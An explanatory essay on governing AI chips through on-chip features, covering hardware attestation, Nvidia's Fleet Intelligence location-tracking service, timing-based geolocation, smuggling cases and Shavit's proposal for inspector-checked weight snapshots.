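# Minimal Attestation or Full On-Chip Enforcement as a First Step in Governing AI Chips

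## The two approaches and what credibility means here

On-chip governance means using features in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure to help verify or enforce rules about the chip's use. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip, and the maker can usually update it after sale. The chips are AI accelerators, the specialised processors used in data centres to train and run large AI models. Some modest proposals would have a chip sign a statement of its identity, log its use, or check for a licence that has to be renewed. Other proposals would have the hardware itself block any computation beyond a fixed limit.

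A government that wants such features can make a minimal start, introducing one narrow feature and leaving the rest for later, or an ambitious start, going straight to hardware that enforces limits. Either first step may turn out to have a flaw, and it then matters how much people still believe in the wider project and which people do.

Much of the current discussion goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS distinguished verification, in which a chip's user makes statements about its use that another party can check, from operating licences, without which the chip stops working. It also noted that much of the technology already exists. Apple uses on-chip features to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial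 designers rarely plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, which is the kind of attacker a government has to worry about.

### Why chips attract rules

Rules about AI could apply to chips, data, algorithms or finished models. People can copy the last three and send them anywhere, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a handful of firms dominate the supply chain: Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in the machines used for fabrication. It puts high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at these chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

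Outsiders can also estimate how many AI chips there are. The research group Epoch AI does so using earnings reports, company disclosures and analyst coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. In January 2026, the group estimated the total at more than 15 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on the performance of one Nvidia processor (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). That is a small number compared with the world's output of chips, but still a great many for inspectors to visit. However, a few large cloud companies own most of them, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

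The concentration helps governance less than it appears to. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs for itself. A feature found only in Nvidia's products would therefore miss most of the largest owner's machines. The concentration also may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points to China's investment in its own chipmaking and to training methods that spread work over distant sites, and estimates that the most demanding mechanisms need six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. Ansari takes this as a reason to fund the research now. It is also a reason to start with something small, since a feature that existing chips can already support does not have to wait for new hardware.

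### Attestation, step by step

Nearly every proposal relies on attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity or state that someone elsewhere can check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. The device is the attester. A verifier examines its evidence, and a relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce sound evidence.

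Nvidia's H100 already performs attestation for cloud customers. Nvidia publishes only high-level descriptions of the system, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how it operates from driver code, patents and their own measurements.

1. At manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into fuses in the silicon. The key is unique to that chip and nobody can rewrite it. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
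2. When the chip starts, code in permanent memory checks the first piece of firmware before letting it run. The chip measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. It then mixes the fused secret with certain of these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, and certifies that key with the first.
3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, a number used only once. This step, which *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for the same generation of chips, stops an owner from recording one good reply and playing it back for ever.
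4. The chip returns a report that contains the challenge and 64 records of measurements, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of that root, in case someone has doctored the driver that would otherwise supply it. It asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values, also from Nvidia.

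NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the results, shows that the query about revoked certificates is also protected against replay. It carries its own single-use number, so nobody can answer it with an old response saying that the certificates have not been revoked.

A reply that passes these checks shows that it came just now from a device that holds a key certified by Nvidia and reports running firmware approved by Nvidia. That assurance depends on the root of trust, the key and circuitry at the bottom of the chain. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. The verifier cannot measure the root, so it has to trust the maker, which in Nvidia's scheme also runs the revocation service and writes the list of approved firmware.

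*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that the reply does not reveal where the machine is. It also does not reveal who is using the machine or for what, and it gives no information about chips that were not queried. An operator can also cut the power or the network, and Gu and colleagues list such denial of service as outside what the system guards against. Any rule that relies on attestation therefore has to specify how to treat a chip that does not reply.

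The same exclusion covers sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the wiring inside. This is reasonable for Nvidia's original purpose. Attestation supports a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter, and a cloud customer uses it to guard against a prying operator. Under a governance scheme, the customer and the operator may be the same company, which would have the chip in its own building and several years to attack it.

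These environments can now cover more than one chip. Gu and colleagues could protect only a single processor on their test machine, and in April 2026 Ansari still considered the lack of multi-chip support the central limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer generation that also encrypts the links between processors. But a statement about one server still covers far less than a statement about a whole training job, which may use many thousands of chips.

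### Five claims of increasing size

The features under discussion differ most usefully in how much they ask people to believe.

| Claim | What has to hold | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| This chip holds key K | The key stays secret and the maker's certificates are sound | Another device that signs with K |
| It is in this country | The same, plus trusted servers at known places and a reliable link between delay and distance | The chip turns up elsewhere |
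| It did this much work | Identity, plus meters that the owner cannot reset | Work that the meter missed |
| It has a valid licence | Identity, plus an issuer, protected memory, a clock or meter, and a means of slowing the chip | A chip at full speed on a forged, copied or expired licence |
| It cannot exceed this limit | Identity, metering and a means of stopping the chip, plus a rule that recognises forbidden work and a barrier that keeps the owner out | Any single route past the limit |

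The order is rough because the claims do not nest perfectly. A chip can hold a valid licence, for instance, without anyone knowing where it is. But all of the claims inherit the weakness of the identity claim, and location is the clearest example. Servers at known places send the chip a challenge and estimate its distance from how long the reply takes. O'Gara and colleagues observe that an owner who can read the chip's key can load it onto another chip in an approved country and use that one to answer. They also describe a subtler attack that does not require reading the key. The distance estimate assumes public internet speeds, so a private fibre line, which carries replies faster, makes the chip seem nearer than it is.

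A claim can also be true without addressing the problem a rule is meant to solve. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that companies in China that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia processors could still rent time on them abroad, a gap that a US rule set out to close in August 2026. Every one of those chips might have reported its location correctly while a company in China was renting it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require some non-US cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool against smuggling. That tool provides claims of identity and location.

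Metering work is hard even though AI chips already count their operations, because the existing counters are meant for performance tuning and the user can reset them. An owner can also split a job among several data centres, so that even accurate meters give the wrong total. Offline licensing, which slows or stops a chip that lacks a fresh signed licence, also depends on the issuer keeping its own key secret. A workload limit can be enforced by a guarantee processor sealed in beside the AI chip or by the chip's own circuits. Either way it is the most demanding mechanism, because it has to hold for everything the chip might ever do and a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

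The more parts a claim depends on, the less likely it is to hold. If it depends on *k* parts, each of which holds independently with probability *p*, the whole claim holds with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If *p* is 0.95, a claim with one part holds 95 per cent of the time, a claim with five parts about 77 per cent and a claim with ten about 60. The figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because all five claims share a root of trust. If someone stole the maker's signing key, a bare statement of identity and an elaborate workload limit would both fail. A minimal start does not protect against that, but it reduces the number of things that can go wrong above the root.

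Flaws also differ in how many chips they affect and whether they can be fixed. When an attacker extracts the key of one chip, the maker can revoke that chip's certificate. A firmware bug requires an update, which the owner may not install. An error in the permanent start-up code can be fixed only by replacing the chip. Ansari makes a similar point about cryptography built into hardware, which has to be replaced if its algorithm falls out of use.

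Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms fits the ordering fairly well. Ansari rates software location checks as near-term, but says on-chip metering, hardware-enforced licences and hardware off-switches still need research and development. Ansari acknowledges that these ratings are one author's reading of the published literature. Chip companies may know more than they publish.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

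How much physical protection a claim needs depends on who has the chip. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if tampering is beyond the capabilities and budget of every relevant attacker, so the term means little until someone names the attackers. A tamper-evident measure allows tampering but leaves traces that an inspector can notice quickly and cheaply, so it requires inspectors and an owner who lets them in.

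CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are anxious not to get caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid detection. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't care who knows. Tamper-evident hardware works by deterring attackers who fear discovery, so it does little in the openly adversarial setting.

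Ansari nevertheless recommends the tamper-evident standard even against state attackers, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Ansari argues that opening and editing chips one at a time in a laboratory does not scale to thousands of them. This argument is persuasive for claims about individual chips but weaker for a cap on how many chips may work together. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients, the model updates that training computes, between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Ansari worries more about a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or fabrication, which would spread through a whole production run.

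### Credibility with whom

Birkholz and colleagues, writing about network engineering, distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about it. Credibility here is a kind of trust. It means how far a named party believes what a mechanism is said to show. A regulator may keep trusting a broken feature because nobody has published the attack that breaks it, and a foreign government may distrust a sound one. Three audiences matter, and they want different things.

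A regulator and its domestic industry share a legal system, so the regulator can demand records, impose fines and send inspectors. A chip feature therefore only has to improve on paperwork. Companies worry about cost, new openings for hackers and false alarms. Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a nuisance in a cluster of thousands of chips.

The buyer state, whose companies import the chips, has to believe that the feature does nothing beyond what the seller describes. Attestation helps little here, since the seller wrote both the firmware and the list of approved firmware. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100 in its protected mode, 1,042 of its register fields still returned values to the host machine, and they asked Nvidia to explain what these fields were for. Updates make the buyer's problem worse, because a seller that can patch a flaw after sale can also add a restriction. CNAS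 presented it as an advantage that a simple software update might apply new export rules to chips. A buyer may therefore see a minimal start as the first step toward a more ambitious scheme.

Under an agreement, the rival state would have to rely on chips' reports about the other side's conduct. If the chips' certificates trace back to an American company's root certificate, China would be taking that company's word about American data centres. O'Gara and colleagues suggest open-source designs that outsiders can examine. Ansari discusses schemes in which several governments must jointly approve a large training run, but classes these as speculative. In Ansari's assessment, the mechanisms that a treaty most needs are also the least mature.

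These audiences can react to the same flaw in opposite ways. A bug that lets owners skip a licence check alarms the regulator but may relieve the buyer, although a bug that lets a stranger shut down chips alarms everyone.

A feature can also fail without having a bug. In August 2025 Nvidia declared that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that such a switch would give hackers a way in, but it was rejecting the idea of a kill switch, not reporting a defect in a product. Ansari likewise calls the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states will refuse to give another country that kind of leverage. Engineers can repair a security flaw, or at least design the next chip without it, but a better-made kill switch would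 not overcome political rejection and may well provoke more of it. Ansari also warns that laws mandating mechanisms that do not yet exist are unenforceable and erode regulatory credibility.

To compare features as different as a serial number and a sealed enclosure, it helps to ask the same four questions of each:

1. What did its makers or sponsors claim for it?
2. What went wrong, or could go wrong?
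3. What happened to the feature itself?
4. What happened to later features of the same kind?

Whether a feature has failed depends on what its makers originally claimed for it. Some tampering discredits a log they described as proof, but not one they described as a deterrent. Several current proposals exist only on paper, and for those the possible failures are the attacks their own designers foresee. What happens to later features bears most directly on the choice of a first step, but it is also the hardest to establish, because a successor can fail or never appear for commercial reasons unrelated to its predecessor's flaw.

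## Device identity and location: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service for companies that run Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the company's main type of AI chip. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine to send readings to a service that Nvidia hosts. On newer chips, the agent also sends signed attestation evidence. The service can identify a chip and suggest where it is, but it cannot stop or slow one, so it is close to a pure example of minimal attestation. Nvidia described the service as optional, but within a year it announced that it would require many of its foreign customers to use it.

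### From option to requirement

Before Nvidia offered chip tracking, a US lawmaker planned to require location checks by law, as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported. That December, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report carried in The Standard, revealed that Nvidia had built a location feature and had been demonstrating it privately. The feature would be an optional software update, available first for Blackwell chips.

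Nvidia's own announcement the same month presented an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for spotting failing parts, overheating and wasted power, and did not mention smuggling or export controls. Nvidia promised that the software could only read data and could not change a chip's settings, and repeated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the service as a possible deterrent to smugglers, though a limited one because customers had to opt in.

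Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, after trials with cloud companies including Lambda and IREN. The first sign that it would make the tool compulsory came in November, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The announcement's passage on Fleet Intelligence gives no starting date and no penalty for providers that do not comply.

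Politics had a good deal to do with the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress the next day, and *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the measures marked a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Martin asked Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, about the tool. Rudometkin was happy to install it if promising to do so would help customers get approval. That makes commercial sense, but it shows only that buyers want the chips, and they may install the agent without having any particular opinion of it.

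Nvidia says the tool currently covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is probably about one per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI estimated in January at more than 15 million H100 equivalents across all makers. The comparison is rough because Nvidia counts GPUs, while Epoch AI measures computing power. Nvidia's own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The new requirement will increase the tool's coverage, although it leaves out American providers and foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

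### What the service records and who sees it

NVIDIA's (2026) public description of the agent lists power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and error codes for each GPU, along with data on the host machine's processor, disks, network and drivers. An operator can see from this data how hard a chip is working, but nothing on the list identifies the model the chip is training or the purpose of the work.

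Fleet Intelligence identifies devices through an inventory and through attestation evidence. The inventory includes serial numbers and machine identifiers, which the agent reads and reports. Customers can check what the agent collects because it is open source. But it runs on their own machines, so a dishonest customer could alter it to send false values. Attestation evidence is harder to fake because the chip signs it. Nvidia's service checks that evidence daily or on demand and records a pass or a fail.

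According to NVIDIA, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Chips from the older Hopper generation, including the H100, can send readings to the service but can't be attested through it, even though the H100 supports attestation for other purposes. A later version added older chips such as the A100. For Hopper and these older chips, the service relies on what the customer's software reports.

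Ordinary bugs can also affect device identity. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, the machine inventory once showed duplicate serial numbers for the GB200, a Blackwell chip, until version 1.3 fixed the problem. Nobody was using the inventory to enforce export law at the time, but an auditor who found the same serial number on two chips today might reasonably suspect fraud.

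Fleet Intelligence data is mainly for the customer's own staff. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a dashboard that users reach through their company's account. The customer can set how long data is kept, and the default is 365 days. Nvidia holds the data because it hosts the service. The Commerce Department's role is less clear. According to Nvidia's announcement, the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", referring to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. That wording suggests that the customer produces the evidence and hands it over, and the announcement does not mention a direct feed to the government.

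The likely vehicle is a signed inventory report, which NVIDIA recommends for audits and regulatory compliance:

1. The customer generates a list of its machines and downloads it with a digital signature from Nvidia.
2. The customer gives both files to the auditor.
3. The auditor obtains Nvidia's public key and uses a free program to check the signature against the list.

A successful check proves that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the entries are true or complete. The customer chooses the period and can restrict the report to certain sites, groups or tags, so a provider with a hundred machines missing from one site could hand over a genuine report on its other sites. An auditor would have to fix the terms of the report in advance and compare the result with shipping records.

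Fleet Intelligence sorts machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains that the zone is whatever the customer's agent passes to the service, so it should not be read as a measured location. A machine with no label appears as "Unassigned". The release notes also mention a separate location field for each machine, but don't explain how the service fills it in.

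### Locating a chip by timing its reply

The public account of how Nvidia measures location comes from a Reuters report of December 2025. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and would be about as accurate as other internet-based services. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* notes that the method does not use GPS. Satellite signals would be a poor choice because they barely reach the inside of a data centre and the owner could fake them.

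In its most secure form, the method begins with a server at a known place sending the chip a fresh random number to sign and return. The server measures the time *t* between sending this challenge and receiving the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where the division by two allows for the journey there and back. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km in total, and the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. Light in glass fibre is slower, at about 200 km per millisecond, which brings the limit down to about 1,000 km. Only the first figure is a law of physics. The second assumes that the whole route is ordinary fibre, and a radio link along part of it could make the assumption false.

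The real distance is usually much shorter than either limit, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 milliseconds and the server cannot safely subtract that time, the delay adds 600 km to the strict limit.

Whether 1,500 km is precise enough depends on how far the server is from the countries to be ruled out. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove very little, since the Chinese border is less than 200 km away. The Singapore server also could not be used to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Malaysia, about a kilometre away across the strait, because the round-trip times would differ by only a few millionths of a second. Adding servers helps,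 because the chip has to be within the limit for each of them, but the method works best for ruling out distant countries.

An owner can also make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying the reply or sending it by a long route. The owner cannot make it look nearer than the strict limit allows, because nobody can sign a random number before it arrives and no reply can travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close. A slow reply might mean that the chip has gone to China, but it might also mean that the network is congested, so timing cannot show that anyone has moved the chip.

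The private-line attack that O'Gara and colleagues describe, in which a fast connection makes a distant chip seem near, does not contradict this. The attack works when the verifier estimates distance from typical internet speeds. Such an estimate is more precise than a limit based on the speed of light, but it can be wrong. The Nvidia official's comparison with other internet services suggests that Nvidia estimates distance this way. The speed-of-light limit would be safer, but it would require more servers close to customers.

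All of this assumes that only the chip can sign the reply. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Shanghai and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in its place. Without the chip's key, the computer has to forward the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signature, and the server can detect the delay. If the smuggler has extracted the key, the computer can sign the challenge immediately, and the server measures the distance to the computer instead of the chip.

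The software also has to time the chip's signed reply itself. If it timed an ordinary network message and collected the signed evidence separately, a smuggler could have the computer in Singapore answer the timed message immediately and then fetch the evidence from Shanghai, however long that took, without extracting any key. Reuters' sources said that the feature would use the chips' confidential computing functions, which could provide the signature, but that doesn't establish whether Nvidia times the signed reply. Fleet Intelligence has no attestation for Hopper chips, so they provide no signed reply to time.

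### What the tool can do about smuggling

Fleet Intelligence could help detect one alleged smuggling scheme. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a claim from unnamed sources that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained Blackwell chips through countries where their sale was legal. Workers reportedly installed the chips in data centres there, waited until the installations passed inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Even an honest inspector could not catch this in a single inspection, but a service that checks each chip daily would at least show that the chips had stopped reporting soon after the inspector left.

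When a machine stops reporting, someone has to act on it. Nvidia's *Usage* guide gives the command for disconnecting a machine from the service and lists retirement and troubleshooting among the ordinary reasons to use it. Power cuts and repairs also stop machines from reporting. The service records when each machine was last seen, and if a customer chooses to have long-absent machines removed automatically, they still appear in inventory reports. But a missing machine is only the start of an inquiry, and Nvidia evidently does not expect the software to complete one, since it will continue to visit customers' sites to check that the products are still there.

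Chips that were never enrolled are a bigger gap. A smuggler who buys through a front company has no reason to install the agent, and Nvidia may not know which data centre should have those chips. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026), Huang told the Senate hearing that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. A requirement on cloud providers applies only at the end of that chain, so it cannot account for chips that went missing earlier.

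The tool cannot address remote rental, because the chips never move. Addressing it requires checks on the customer, which the Commerce Department's remote access rules are meant to introduce.

### Huang before the Senate

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government needed to work together (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded under questioning that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

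The senators were more concerned with Nvidia than with its software. Much of the hearing dealt with Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, and with Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was sending chips to China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, a practice that location checks cannot detect. Pete Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

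Technical specialists have different worries. The software experts Reuters cited thought Nvidia could build location verification without weakening its chips' security, and O'Gara and colleagues are concerned mainly with stolen keys and misleading network speeds. Better engineering could address those concerns, but it would do little to reassure Scott or Ricketts, who doubt whether Nvidia would report bad news about its own customers. Nvidia sells the chips, checks their evidence and signs the reports, and every smuggled chip it finds embarrasses it. The prospect of prosecution gives it a reason to report them, but a regulator could trust the findings more if someone else ran the timing servers and received the raw results.

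### What a public failure would discredit

Suppose investigators find a warehouse of Nvidia chips in China. If the chips were never enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, the discovery shows that coverage is poor, which Nvidia's own figures already suggest. If they were enrolled and then stopped reporting, the tool worked, and whoever ignored the missing reports is to blame. If that was Nvidia, its reputation as the tool's operator could suffer badly, even though every signature was valid.

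It would be more awkward to find a chip running in China while its current report placed it in Malaysia. The cause might simply be a false site label or a relay that exploited loose timing. Nvidia could correct either in software, and neither would cast doubt on the chip's key. An extracted key would be more serious. If someone had extracted a single chip's key at great expense in a laboratory, Nvidia could revoke that chip's certificate. But a cheap method that worked on every Blackwell chip would undermine attestation for the whole generation, including for cloud customers who use it to protect their data and have no interest in export controls. Other makers' chips depend on different keys, but a legislator who had just watched Nvidia's system fail might overlook this.

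Nvidia could recover more easily from theft of the key that signs the inventory reports. It would issue a new key, and customers would download their reports again with fresh signatures. Until then, forged reports would pass the auditor's check. Nvidia does not record its signatures in a public log, where outsiders might notice one it had not made, though it maintains that verification is sound without one. It advises anyone whose check fails to ask the customer for a fresh copy before concluding that the report is forged. That is reasonable after a change of keys, but it also lets a forger blame a failed check on an outdated copy.

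The more likely failures would therefore harm the tool or Nvidia but not attestation, provided that people understand what the tool was supposed to do. Huang's phrase "help detect and prevent" could still be accurate even if many chips were smuggled. Press coverage has been less careful. Stanciuc's article describes a system that makes foreign cloud providers prove where each rented GPU is, and a reader who took that literally would treat the first false location as proof that the system doesn't work.

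Nvidia has put its credibility with foreign buyers at some risk. In December 2025 it offered them an optional maintenance service, and eleven months later it announced that many of them would have to use it to show that they comply with American export law. There has been no technical failure, the software still only reads data, and Nvidia has not broken its promise about kill switches. But any buyer who suspected that an optional feature would become compulsory was right, and now has less reason to believe Nvidia's next assurance about what its chips will never do.

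## Usage logging: weight snapshots checked by inspectors

Fleet Intelligence can show that a chip is busy, but not whether it is training a model that breaks a rule. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 large language model, proposes a log that could help inspectors detect such training. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it held, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that matched every fingerprint they found. Shavit intended the system both for governments supervising their own companies and for rival states checking on each other. In both cases, Shavit assumes a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it can still appear to comply.

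### What the chip does and what it leaves to others

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many of them for one chip's memory, so developers split them into pieces, called shards, and spread these across many chips. Every step of training changes each shard, so its exact values depend on all the training that came before. Shavit's scheme uses the shard as evidence of that training:

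1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the shard to the developer's own storage. Shavit's estimates assume one such snapshot every ten days on average. If the schedule were fixed, the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the shard. It either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
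3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering, either at the data centre or at a neutral site.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the stored shard and a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings and periodic copies of the whole model. Computers that both sides trust then test whether the transcript leads to the shard.

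The chip doesn't apply any rules itself, so a government can change them without changing the chip. The same transcript can show how much computation a run used, what data went into it or how well the resulting model performs on a test. The chip keeps working whatever its log contains. But if it sends its hashes to a server, it must wait for an acknowledgement before resuming, so a server failure could halt the work. Keeping the hashes on the chip avoids that risk.

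The scheme requires only a limited change to the chip, but it also needs a registry, an inspectorate, trusted computing clusters and large amounts of storage, since a single copy of a model may take up terabytes. A government could require the logging firmware first and build the rest later, but nobody would check the logs until the rest was in place.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a share *p* of a developer's chips took part in an undeclared training run, and that inspectors pick *n* chips at random. Each pick misses the run with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of finding at least one chip that took part is

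1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1 per cent, 300 inspections give about a 95 per cent chance of detection, whether the developer owns 30,000 chips or 3 million. But a run of a given size is a smaller share of a larger fleet. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 but only 0.01 per cent of a fleet of 10 million, where the same 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 inspections.

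To reveal a training run, a chip that took part must also have logged a snapshot during it. If snapshots occur at random at an average rate of *f* per day, the chance of at least one in *t* days is 1 − *e*<sup>−*ft*</sup>. At Shavit's rate of 0.1 a day, the chance over 30 days is 95 per cent. The need for a snapshot therefore lowers the overall chance of detection only from 95 to 94 per cent.

A developer gains little by changing the length of a training run or the number of chips it uses. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, because inspectors get more rounds of sampling. Using more chips for less time does not help either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same.

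Shavit estimated how many inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, assuming that all the chips are H100s:

| Operations in the run | Fleet of 100,000 chips | Fleet of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 | 6,020 |

The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the forbidden size, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. An inspectorate can allow for this by halving the run size it targets.

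For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Catching such a run would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026 was about half of what Shavit assumed, so the figure is not yet out of date.

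These numbers hold only if the registry is complete, the sampling is random and the logs are intact. If a run takes place entirely on unregistered chips, *p* is zero and no number of inspections will find it. Unregistered chips could include smuggled ones and the hundreds of thousands that makers sold before anyone proposed a registry. Shavit would exempt some registered chips too, because firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Inspectors also have to draw individual chips from the whole registry, because three hundred chips from one building reveal little about a run in another.

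Intact logs are harder to guarantee. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's defences, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. Suppose the developer has tampered with every chip in the run and inspectors detect this in only half the chips they check. The effective share falls from 1 per cent to 0.5, and 300 inspections give a 78 per cent chance of detection. More inspections would make up the difference. But if a firmware bug lets the developer erase hashes without a trace, even inspecting every chip in the fleet might not reveal it.

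### Checking the training record

Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much compute as the original. Shavit instead builds on Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method. The checker picks a few stretches between saved copies of the model, repeats the training there, and checks whether the resulting weights are nearly the same. To protect trade secrets, the developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript. It then loads the real data into a trusted cluster with no outside connection, which outputs a pass or a fail.

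The match can only be approximate, because tiny hardware differences make even honest repetitions produce slightly different weights, and a forger can exploit some of that tolerance. By 2023 researchers had published ways to fool Proof-of-Learning. Shavit suggested defences, such as requiring every run to begin from weights produced by a known random-number generator, so that a developer cannot pass off a half-trained model as a fresh start. But Shavit left a provably secure and efficient check as an open problem.

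Researchers have since made good progress. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest repetitions differ across ten GPUs and rejected any result outside that range. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, whereas three earlier checks, including Proof-of-Learning, each failed in at least one setting. The method added 14.3 per cent to the computation in their test on a Qwen3 language model. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) removed these differences by making the arithmetic deterministic, and reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

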